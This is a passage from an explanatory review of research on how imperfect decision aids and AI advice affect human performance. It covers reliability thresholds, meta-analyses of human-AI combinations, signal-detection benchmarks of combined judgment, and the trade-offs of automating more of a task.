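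The scoring discards a lot of information because significance depends on the number of people tested as well as the size of the difference. If an aid improves performance by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 50 people per group will probably find a significant benefit and score +1, while one with 20 per group will probably score 0. Among the effects that Rein and colleagues later calculated, a benefit of 0.43 was significant and one of 1.06 was not. A score of 2 also depends on which other aids the experimenters tested.

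Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticized a review of situation awareness for using significance both to score results and to select them, which exaggerates effects. Wickens and Dixon kept the nonsignificant results, so that criticism applies less to them. But they scored those results as zero, which treats a large uncertain benefit, a large uncertain harm and no effect as the same result.

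### The same question with effect sizes

Rein and colleagues replaced the scores with effect sizes. They kept nine of the earlier studies and added three others, for a total of 34 comparisons from 12 studies. (They name eight studies that they dropped, one too many if they started with 16 and kept nine.) The line that best fitted their data was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

where d is the effect size and reliability is a proportion between 0 and 1. An aid neither helps nor harms when d is zero, so the crossover point is

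reliability = 4.64 / 7.11 = 0.65

Each additional 10 percentage points of reliability is associated with a performance gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. The equation predicts a small loss at 60% reliability (d = −0.37) and a very large benefit at 90% (d = +1.76).

To see how much the result depended on particular comparisons, Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples of 34 comparisons from their data, allowing repeats, and fitted a line to each. The middle 95% of the crossover points ran from 39% to 72%. That range is too wide to help a designer much, since an aid at the lower end would be wrong more often than right.

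Even this range is probably too narrow, because the method treats every comparison as independent. Four of the 34 comparisons come from the experiment in which Dixon and colleagues gave students a hard-to-read gauge, and all four use the same eight unaided students as their baseline. If those eight were unusually good, all four effects would be too negative.

The table compares the equation's predictions with some of the results, including those from a visual search experiment by Galster and colleagues (2001), a driving experiment by Lehto and colleagues (2000), and a study by Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) in which students watched for events in a simplified air traffic task.

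| Task | Reliability | Predicted effect | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-read gauge, with tracking | 60% | −0.37 | −2.37, −2.23, −1.01, +0.37 |
| Gauges on a simulated drone | 64% | −0.09 | −0.78, −0.68, −0.43, −0.42 |
| Visual search (Galster) | 67% | +0.12 | +2.89, +3.23 |
| Driving (Lehto) | 71% | +0.41 | +1.07 |
| Visual search (St. John and Manes) | 75% | +0.69 | +1.02, +1.84 |
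| Event detection (Hitchcock) | 95% | +2.11 | +0.43, +0.50 |
| Visual search (St. John and Manes) | 95% | +2.11 | +5.78, +6.46 |

The equation's predictions are often far off. The 67% reliable search aid helped several times as much as the 95% reliable detection aid, although the equation predicts that the detection aid would help more. Reliability explains only 24% of the variation in effect size, so most of the variation must come from other differences between the experiments and from chance.

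Errors in individual effect sizes don't seem to be the main problem. Some of the values for the hard-to-read gauge appear too large, and the effect size for Skitka's flight task is given as zero but should be about +0.5. Correcting these moves the crossover point only from 65% to 64%.

### Little evidence below 65%

All eight comparisons below the crossover point come from the two University of Illinois studies in which alarms left people worse off, and seven of the eight effects are negative. Of the 26 comparisons at 67% reliability and above, 22 are positive, two are zero and two are negative. Both negative ones also come from the drone study.

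The conclusion that aids less than about 65% reliable do harm therefore rests on one research group and two similar tasks. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have estimated a crossover from the other ten studies alone. A line fitted to the remaining 24 comparisons reaches zero at a reliability of about 30%, but that figure is an extrapolation, because none of those experiments tested an aid below 67%.

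Wickens and Dixon had somewhat more evidence of harm. Five of their 16 studies found significantly worse performance on at least one measure, but Rein and colleagues excluded three of these because they did not directly compare the aid with manual work. For the same reason, Rein and colleagues also excluded evidence in favor of unreliable aids, such as the experiment in which a 60% reliable aid improved performance in a very difficult search for targets from a drone.

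### The search experiments at the other end

The largest benefits come from the visual search experiments in *Making unreliable automation useful* (St. John and Manes, 2002). Students searched for targets on an artificial display with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time. The 95% reliable aid had effect sizes of 5.78 and 6.46, so large that hardly anyone without it could have matched the people who had it. Effect sizes can be this large partly because people may score very similarly on a simple, artificial task, which makes the standard deviation small and the effect size large.

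The aid's error rates suggest that it was so useful because it narrowed the search. The published figures fit a task with ten non-targets for every target. Out of 110 objects, the 95% reliable aid would then mark about 9.5 of the 10 targets and only 5 of the 100 non-targets. If people could see which objects it had marked, they could find almost all the targets by looking at about 15 objects instead of 110. Even the 75% reliable aid would have reduced a first search to about 33 objects, although only 23% of those it marked were targets. The students with the hard-to-read gauge had no search to narrow, because there was only one gauge and they had to read it anyway.

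When Rein and colleagues left out the two largest effects, the crossover point moved only slightly, from 65% to 62%, but the relationship between reliability and benefit became much weaker. Reliability now explained 13% of the variation in effect size, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.046). The slope fell by about half, so a 10-point increase in reliability was associated with a gain of less than 0.4 standard deviations.

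The overall trend depends heavily on one laboratory's poor results at low reliability and two exceptionally good results at high reliability. Without both sets of results, the remaining 22 comparisons show slightly smaller benefits at higher reliability, mainly because of the search aid that Galster and colleagues tested. Without that aid as well, the trend line is almost flat.

### A better aid usually helps more on the same task

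Reliability still matters. Six of the twelve studies tested imperfect aids at two levels of reliability, and in all six the more reliable aid had the better average effect. For example, when Lehto and colleagues raised the reliability of a driving aid from 71% to 96%, the effect size rose from 1.07 to 1.69. These comparisons are more informative than a line fitted through all the studies, because the task stays the same within each study.

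The reliability at which an aid begins to help differs from task to task. A straight line through the two average effects in the drone study would reach zero at about 87%. The same figure is about 63% for an experiment on telling friendly from hostile soldiers, and below 30% for the driving aid. Extending a line from two points is too crude a method for these figures to be used in design, but they are so far apart that an average crossover point would be a poor guide to any one task.

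The accounting rule gives a reason to expect this, since the break-even reliability depends on how well people do without the aid. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, cite research on mammography in which computer-generated cues helped the less able readers and made the best ones worse, although the cues were equally reliable for both groups. Rein and colleagues had the same worry about air traffic controllers. Most participants in the pooled studies were novices with plenty of room to improve, whereas an expert might lose accuracy even with an aid that is right 80 or 90% of the time.

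An aid can also do harm above the supposed threshold if consulting it takes time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) imagines a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. The person considers each recommendation and accepts half of them. After rejecting one, the person has to solve the problem in the time that remains, and is right only 40% of the time. If the accepted advice is no better than the rest, overall accuracy is

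(0.5 × 70%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 55%

which is worse than the person would have done without the aid. To break even under these assumptions, the aid would have to be right 80% of the time. Alternatively, the person could accept two-thirds of its advice instead of half, which shows that the same 70% reliable aid can help or harm depending on how someone uses it.

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) shows mathematically that giving a weak aid too much weight can make a person perform worse than they would alone, but giving it too little weight does not. Whether a 65% reliable aid causes harm therefore depends partly on whether people realize how weak it is.

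### Hit rate and positive predictive value are no better

Rein and colleagues also tried to predict the benefit from other properties of the aid. Neither its hit rate nor its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were true, correlated significantly with effect size (0.18 for each). This is less surprising given that an aid can reach a 100% hit rate by alerting almost all the time. The false-alarm aid for the hard-to-read gauge did roughly that, and it had some of the worst effects in the analysis. Yet its positive predictive value was 56%, compared with 23% for the 75% reliable search aid, which improved performance considerably.

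As expected, the data at first showed a weak trend toward less benefit from aids that gave more false alarms. The trend reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four influential comparisons. Only 22 comparisons had a known false alarm rate to begin with, so neither trend is good evidence about the effect of false alarms.

### A conflict probe that passes and fails the test

The reanalysis was meant to show whether the FAA's conflict probe was accurate enough for the main radar display. The meaning of "reliability" is a bigger difficulty here than the value of the threshold. Besides the Chicago traffic, Rein and colleagues used tests on about 17,000 encounters recorded at the Washington center. Engineers had shifted the flights in time to create conflicts, since controllers resolve most real ones before they happen. Because the probe gave some alert for almost every conflict, the Washington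 tests also counted late alerts as misses.

The table shows the probe's reliability before and after changes to its software and settings. For Washington, where engineers tried 30 versions of the changes, each figure is the best that any version achieved.

| Traffic | Reliability, counting all correct rejections | Reliability, counting none | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, before | 91.8% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
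| Washington, after | 96.4% | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| Chicago, before | 87.6% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Chicago, after | 94.8% | 24.4% | 24.5% |

Even the old probe easily passes both the 65% and 70% thresholds if every correct rejection counts, but even the improved probe falls far short of both if none do. Based on the Chicago figures, the improved probe would reach 65% if about one in twelve of its correct rejections counted, and 70% if about one in nine did.

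The FAA's engineers also tried a less rigid way of scoring. Under the standard definition, two aircraft passing just over five miles apart are not in conflict, so an alert about them is false, even though many controllers would watch such a pair closely. The engineers instead counted such pairs as partial conflicts and gave the probe partial credit for alerts about them. This raised the best reliability for Washington, calculated without correct rejections, to 33%, still far too low to pass.

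However, failing the stricter test may not mean much. When an aid misses very few events, its reliability without correct rejections is almost the same as its positive predictive value (see the last two columns), which did not predict whether an aid helped. Willems and colleagues later found that controllers performed better with the probe's alerts on the main display, even though many of the alerts were unwanted.

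The pooled experiments behind the threshold have the same ambiguity. Even for a single experiment, published descriptions can differ. Schuler describes two combat identification aids tested by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) as 67% and 80% reliable, while Rein and colleagues list them as 75% and 88% reliable. Schuler's figures are the shares of alerts that were true. The weaker aid thus falls below the 70% threshold by one account and above it by the other. (Its measured effect was a benefit of 0.75, though this was not statistically significant.)

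### Later pooled studies

Schuler's University of Michigan dissertation includes a newer meta-analysis of alarms and similar aids, but it examines how people use them. It covers experiments in which people had another task at the same time. Schuler separated the aid's positive predictive value from its negative predictive value (the share of its silences that are correct) instead of combining the two kinds of accuracy in one percentage.

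People more often acted on an aid's alerts without checking when more of the alerts were true (a regression coefficient of 0.74), and more often relied on its silences when more of those were correct (0.89). They seemed more sensitive to errors in the silences than in the alerts, although that difference was only marginally significant.

This pattern makes a sharp threshold less likely, because the extra checks can offset some of the harm from a less reliable aid. But the checks also take time from the other task, and Schuler's meta-analysis does not measure whether people do better with the aid than by hand.

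The largest recent synthesis does compare people working with and without an aid, but the aid is generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the experiments, extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and pool them. People with AI did better than people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower. Haag (2026) also found an average benefit from AI advice with an explanation, compared with unaided decisions, in experiments with 4,589 participants.

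Vaccaro and colleagues found that the best predictor of the benefit was whether the AI or the person performed better alone. People gained a lot when the AI was better, but not when they were better. This part of the analysis is exploratory, and only a minority of the experiments measured the AI alone. Still, it suggests that a fixed minimum such as 70% is the wrong kind of standard, because an aid with that accuracy would outperform some users but not others. The synthesis did not estimate a minimum reliability. It also excluded simple rule-based aids, so the average benefit should not be applied to a gauge alarm or a conflict probe.

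Two recent experiments tested aids that were right well under 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had students judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, either alone or with an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. With only two possible answers, the 50% aid gave no useful information. It made students slightly slower than working alone (an effect of about 0.3), and the 82% aid did not make them significantly faster. The analysis left out four of the 36 students because they were usually wrong on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong. The aid's errors had affected these students most, so the results may understate its harm.

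In the other experiment, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made judgments, saw an AI's advice and then judged again. The advice was right 66% of the time for most of them and 55% for the rest. Average accuracy rose from 55% to 73% overall, and from 57% to 78% among those with the 55% accurate AI. Among the groups whose AI was 66% accurate, people's final answers were more accurate when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Advice that is often wrong can therefore help if people can see when to doubt it. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second chance to answer.

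The 70% rule is useful only as a rough warning that some poor aids leave people worse off. It is not a reliable minimum, because aids that were right well under 70% of the time have helped, and people who are already good at a task may need an aid that is right far more often than that. A designer would learn more from a small trial with an unaided group than from knowing how often the aid is right.

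## Do people and aids together do as well as they could?

People can do better with an aid than without it and still miss much of its potential benefit. Suppose a person is right 77% of the time alone and 81% of the time with an aid that is itself right 84% of the time. The aid has helped, but the person would have done better by always following it, and the best possible combination of the two judgments would have been right 89% of the time. A comparison with manual work shows only that the aid helped. Measuring how much better the person could have done requires comparing their aided performance with the aid alone and with the best possible combination.

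### The best possible combination

Both standards are easiest to state in terms of sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell events from non-events. Each case provides some evidence, such as how suspicious a shape on an X-ray looks. The evidence varies from case to case but is stronger on average for real events. Sensitivity is the gap between the average for events and the average for non-events, in standard deviations. It can be calculated from two rates:

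d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person is only guessing. A hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of 2. Someone more ready to say "yes" might have rates of 93% and 31%, but their d′ would still be 2.

If the person and the aid make independent errors, the best strategy is to add up their evidence, giving each a weight in proportion to its d′. The gap between events and non-events is then d′₁² + d′₂², and the standard deviation is the square root of the same sum. Dividing the first by the second gives

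best combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

A person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0 could therefore reach a combined d′ of √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5. The table converts this into accuracy, assuming equal numbers of events and non-events and no bias toward either answer.

| | d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.5 | 77% |
| Aid alone | 2.0 | 84% |
| Best combination, independent errors | 2.5 | 89% |
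| Best combination, aid answers only yes or no | 2.3 | 88% |
| Best combination, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.1 | 85% |

The fourth row is for an aid that gives a verdict but not the strength of its evidence. It uses an approximation from *Online Supplement 1* that subtracts 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂ from the sum under the square root.

In the last row, the person and the aid tend to go wrong on the same cases, perhaps because a blurred image misleads both. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the rule becomes

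best combined d′ = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρ·d′₁·d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

In this example, the person adds nothing to the aid once the correlation reaches 0.75.

Combining a person with an aid also gains little when one is much better than the other. If the person's d′ is 1.0 and the aid's is 3.0, even a perfect combination raises accuracy only from the aid's 93% to 94%. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* concludes that adding a person to a very sensitive system may make its performance worse.

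*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that AI advice would never make people perform worse if they weighed it perfectly, allowing for any overlap with their own information. Real users often weigh it wrongly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments.

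### Blue and orange dots

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how far people fall short of what they could achieve with an aid. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in squares where the split was only about 52 to 48. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, after practicing both ways, and learned after every image whether the answer was right.

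The aid had a d′ of 3, which made it right 93% of the time, and the experimenters told participants so. In the first and third experiments, it showed a color and a rating of the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it showed only the color. The third experiment added points for correct answers.

In all three, people were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have scored 93% by copying the aid. The best possible combination of person and aid would have been right about 96% of the time.

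Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven strategies for combining the two judgments. The last column shows how much better or worse each strategy would have done than the participants did.

| Strategy | d′ compared with actual performance |
|---|---|
| Add up both sets of evidence, with the best weights | +1.00 |
| Add them up with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Require less evidence for the color the aid chose, by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
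| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Always follow whichever is better | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid on 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | −0.27 |

Participants beat only the coin toss. The aid raised their d′ by 0.54, about a third of the possible gain.

People seem to have let the aid's verdict influence them, but only about half as much as it should have. Each person may instead have followed the aid on a fixed share of disagreements, with the share varying from almost none to almost all across people. This fits the data equally well, but Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation because the second requires people to have no common tendency at all. Following the aid at random on 93% of disagreements came closest to people's scores, but they probably did not use this strategy because they agreed with the aid less often than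 it predicts.

#### The ignored ratings

The strength ratings made no detectable difference. The aid improved d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without.

People could have benefited from the aid's ratings without difficult mathematics. Judging by its settings, the aid was right 99% of the time when its rating was above 1 and 80% of the time when the rating was lower. Someone who followed the aid when its rating was high and used their own judgment when it was low would have been right on about 95% of the images, more than the aid alone. Participants did not know these percentages, but they had some chance of noticing the pattern from the feedback. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have ignored the ratings to save effort.

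In other experiments, information about an aid's certainty did seem useful. In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, Swanson (2010) had people search for an abnormal "cell" among random shapes, with or without an aid that had a d′ of 2. Every version of the aid improved detection, and versions that could answer "uncertain" tended to help slightly more. In *Beyond Accuracy*, people were more likely to outperform both their own first answers and the AI when the AI's confidence was more informative. They had already answered once, which may have made them pay more attention to the AI's confidence than people who see a rating before the image.

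### Baggage and faces

People did no better with images more realistic than the dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) describes three experiments in which people looked for a knife in X-ray images of bags, with an aid that was again 93% reliable. This time their performance came closest to the coin toss. Changing when the aid's verdict appeared or how common knives were made little difference.

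People may combine judgments better with each other than with a machine. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people with an aid achieved much less of the possible benefit than pairs of people did. These aids gave no reasons for their judgments, so people could not discuss disagreements with them as they can with another person.

Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalyzed five experiments in which people judged faces with help from a facial recognition system. In all five, the people with help did worse than the system alone.

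Better aids may widen the gap between actual and possible performance. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 people that varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. People fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the two situations in which they should have depended on the aid most. The gap can grow even when a better aid helps people more, because the aid also raises the best possible performance, and the participants did not increase their dependence on it enough to keep up.

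### Underuse and overuse

Suppose a person and an aid give their shared answer when they agree and toss a coin to choose between their answers when they disagree. Their joint accuracy is then exactly halfway between their separate accuracies. If the aid is more accurate than the person, the pair will therefore beat the manual baseline but do worse than the aid alone.

More generally, a person beats the aid only by correcting more of its errors than they add. In the terms of the accounting rule, this means

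(1 − r)·b > r·(1 − a)

The left side is the share of events on which the person is right to overrule the aid, and the right side is the share on which the person is wrong to overrule it. In the flight task, the two shares were nearly equal, and the aided group matched its aid's score of 88%.

In the endoscopy study that Campagner and colleagues tabulated, the AI's advice helped clinicians, but they still did worse than the AI, which is the more common result. With advice, they made about 414 correct judgments where the AI was wrong and about 700 incorrect ones where it was right.

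The 700 errors are underuse, since the clinicians rejected good advice. They also gave the wrong answer on 438 judgments where the AI was wrong, and some of these errors were overuse. Overuse alone can't make a person do worse than the aid in a yes-or-no task, because someone who always follows the aid will perform as well as it does. But people who overuse the aid miss corrections that could have made up for their underuse. Telling people to trust an aid more, or less, is therefore a crude remedy when the same people both underuse and overuse it.

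People who can't judge a good aid's individual answers may find it hard to do better than by always following it. Swanson cites an experiment by Wiegmann in which people used an 80% reliable aid. Those who usually agreed with it were about 80% accurate and outperformed those who agreed less often.

### A tracker that takes over part of the work

People did better than both standards of solo performance when they could divide the work with the automation. In *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula, 1998), eight people tracked up to eight moving targets on a display like a ship's. New signals arrived every 40 seconds, and about six of them were usually noise. Participants had to match the rest to the targets, but there was too little time to do it all by hand. They could hand any target over to an automatic tracker and take it back if the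 tracker lost it.

| Tracker | Share of targets the tracker could follow correctly | Share followed by person and tracker together |
|---|---|---|
| Not working | – | 66% |
| Low reliability | 53% | 80% |
| Moderate reliability | 70% | 89% |
| High reliability | 78% | 92% |

Even the least successful working tracker, which did worse than an unaided person, raised the total by 14 percentage points. The tracker saved participants time on the targets it could follow, and the display showed them which ones it had lost, so they didn't have to choose between the tracker's result and their own for every target. The figures for the tracker alone are estimates of what it would have achieved with all eight targets, because a person had to find each target before the tracker could follow it.

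People used the tracker more when it was more reliable, but their use also depended on how well they did without it. Four participants gave it fewer targets than it could follow, and the other four gave it more. The light users had tracked about 20% more targets than the heavy users when the tracker was not working, so they had less need of it. With a working tracker, the two groups did about equally well.

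However, the heavy users checked the tracker less. They left the most reliable tracker following the wrong signal for 4.3% of targets, compared with 1.2% for the light users. In the scenario where targets most often passed close together, the figures were 10.9% and 2.3%. They usually had time to correct these errors, since people now finished their work in less than 20 of the 40 seconds.

In a second experiment, McFadden and colleagues gave 20 people a tracker that could follow 89% of targets in some sessions and 60% in others. Seventeen of them used it about as much at 60% as at 89%. Trying the less reliable tracker did little harm, because they could still recover the targets it lost. On average, the groups followed between 80% and 96% of targets, depending on the tracker's reliability and the number of targets.

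#### Changes with practice

In the dot task, participants saw at most 150 images with the aid. *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, by Schuler and Yang, examined how people's use of an aid changes over a session. Forty-one students did 100 ten-second trials in which they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centered and looked for people in four photographs. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe" and was right on 80 of the trials.

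| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts obeyed without checking | 29% | 54% |
| "Safe" messages accepted without checking | 44% | 65% |
| Detection score | 102 | 99 |
| Tracking score | 156 | 202 |

On average, people moved toward following the aid about as often as it was right, but few individuals did so. By the end, 16 of the 41 obeyed more than 90% of alerts without checking, and 15 obeyed fewer than 10%. Twenty people accepted nearly all "safe" messages, which were right more often than alerts (84% against 70%).

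Practice did not improve detection, the task the aid supported. The students instead used the aid to free time for tracking, and their total score rose. Some of that rise must come from practice with the joystick, which the experiment cannot separate from the effect of the aid.

### People working with AI

Comparing people and aids together with the aid alone matters much more now that AI systems can do many tasks from start to finish. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23.

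The results depended on who was better to begin with:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 (not significant) |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as text or an image, in creation tasks. The two kinds of task differed significantly, although the gain in creation tasks was not itself significant.

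Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People sorting bird images were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. However, by the combination rule, even perfect use of both judgments would have raised accuracy on the hotel reviews only to about 73.5%, assuming independent errors, so people could gain very little by overruling the AI and could lose a lot.

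#### Has the loss disappeared?

Later work gives some reasons to doubt that the loss is inevitable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in the studies it covered from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed all 74 papers and found that most experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. Those that did had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. Feedback alone is not enough, since people in the dot task received it after every image and still did worse than their aid.

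Newer experiments with generative AI also show this loss. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual ones reduced the loss to 0.20, which was still significant.

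In these experiments, AI alone was clearly better than people at decision tasks and about equal to them at creation tasks. This helps explain why people gained more from AI on decision tasks, where they also had more chances to replace a better AI answer with a worse one. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect from them.

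Even when a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person may be worth keeping if they add many small errors but prevent a few disastrous ones. In other cases, the law or professional rules require a human decision, so the relevant comparison is with fully manual work.

Dividing the work may be more promising than having people approve or reject complete answers. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task, compared with both people alone and the better of the two alone. This is only a correlation across experiments that also differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two could easily have been due to chance.

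## Conditions that decide whether an imperfect aid helps

Two aids that are right equally often can have opposite effects on performance. Under the accounting rule, the effect also depends on how accurate people are with the aid when it is right (a) and when it is wrong (b), and on how accurate they are by hand on the same events (m1 and m2). A designer can therefore improve the result by raising a or b as well as reliability (r), but some changes that raise a also lower b.

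### How much of the work the automation does

Automation can draw attention to a problem, diagnose it, recommend a response or carry the response out. The more of this work it does, the higher its degree of automation. For example, an aid that recommends one action has a higher degree of automation than one that offers several to choose from.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it after a failure. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

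| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the automated task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance of that task by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance of other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Each figure is an average of rank correlations from separate experiments, on a scale from −1 to +1. The correlations measure how consistently results changed with the degree of automation, but not the size of the change. The measure of situation awareness included omission and commission errors, which the researchers took as signs that people had lost track of what was happening.

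The benefit while the automation works has the best support. The other four results are less certain because they come from one-tailed tests, and none would be statistically significant with the usual two-tailed tests.

The trade-off seemed sharpest where automation went from supplying information to choosing an action. In six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. However, the results for the individual experiments imply that the −0.90 is an average of only two experiments, both by the same three researchers in Berlin. In one of these, the loss appeared only when the automation carried out actions itself, not when it recommended them.

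#### Three aids for a life-support system

That experiment is the first of two by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In it, 56 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm announced a fault, they had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the system stable by hand for the minute the repair took. They also had to do two smaller tasks at the same time.

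Fourteen students worked by hand throughout. Each of the others used one of three aids during three of the five 40-minute blocks. One aid diagnosed the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one.

| | By hand | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis and automatic actions |
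|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses on the ordinary faults | 91% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Students who got the last fault wrong | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The students with automatic actions ordered the right repair fastest, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other two aided groups. But in the final block, when everyone worked by hand again, they were slightly worse at keeping the system stable than they had been at the start, while the other two aided groups had improved.

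The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. This makes sense because all three aids automated the diagnosis to the same extent and differed only in how much they automated the steps after it.

The manual group provides the baseline needed to apply the accounting rule. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, so b was about 57%, compared with 93% by hand. Over 19 faults, the average student gained about 1.6 correct diagnoses where the aid was right and lost about 0.4 where it was wrong. With the same accuracies, the break-even reliability would be about 80%, similar to that in Skitka's flight task. This estimate is rough because b comes from a single fault.

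#### Better evidence for the line between informing and choosing

Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) that tested wrong advice directly. Pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail with no aid, an aid that identified where the ice was, or an aid that also recommended what to do. Pilots with either aid did better than unaided pilots when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong. This difference was larger for the aid that made recommendations.

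A test with a simulated robotic arm supports the same conclusion. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares people who steered the arm by hand, people who steered it with a line showing the correct path, and people who supervised an autopilot. After six trials without errors, wrong coordinates directed the arm into a table on the seventh. The manual group also received the wrong coordinates, so the comparison on that trial is fair. The autopilot group performed best in the first six trials and worst in the seventh. The line also improved performance in the error-free trials, and when it was wrong, people who had it did little worse than the manual group.

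The air traffic experiment by Bowden and colleagues is an exception, because participants missed failures of the highlighting more often than failures of the software that resolved conflicts.

On balance, automating more of a task tends to raise a and lower b. The more automated of two equally reliable aids is the better choice when

r × (rise in a) > (1 − r) × (fall in b)

If automating the response raised accuracy by 4 percentage points when the aid was right and lowered it by 40 when the aid was wrong, it would improve overall accuracy only if the aid were right more than about 91% of the time (40/44). The same trade-off applies to cars that steer themselves while the driver supervises.

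#### Do trained crews show the same effect?

Most of these experiments tested students, but Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear plant crews in a full control-room simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Workload and performance after a failure did not change in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

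In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. The automation helped crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve in the plant did not close. They also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The situation awareness questions were about which readings were important, and an experienced operator could answer them without knowing the current values.

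The objection about the valve seems decisive on the question of failures. If the automation never failed, the experiment measured *a* at each degree of automation but not *b*. The experiment does show that more automation doesn't necessarily make skilled crews less able to handle a fault in the plant.

Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports similar benefits in another complex control environment. Workload fell as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted operation, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But a disruption need not be a failure of the automation, so this result may also provide little evidence about b.

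In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether ranking systems by how much they automate helps designers of complex systems at all. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in real control rooms.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

How an aid fails mainly affects b. In a 2015 experiment, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated environmental system, some with a decision aid and some without. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning gave one group wrong advice and another group none.

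When the aid was right, people using it diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort than the unaided group. They became slower and less accurate when it gave wrong advice or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly made people slower.

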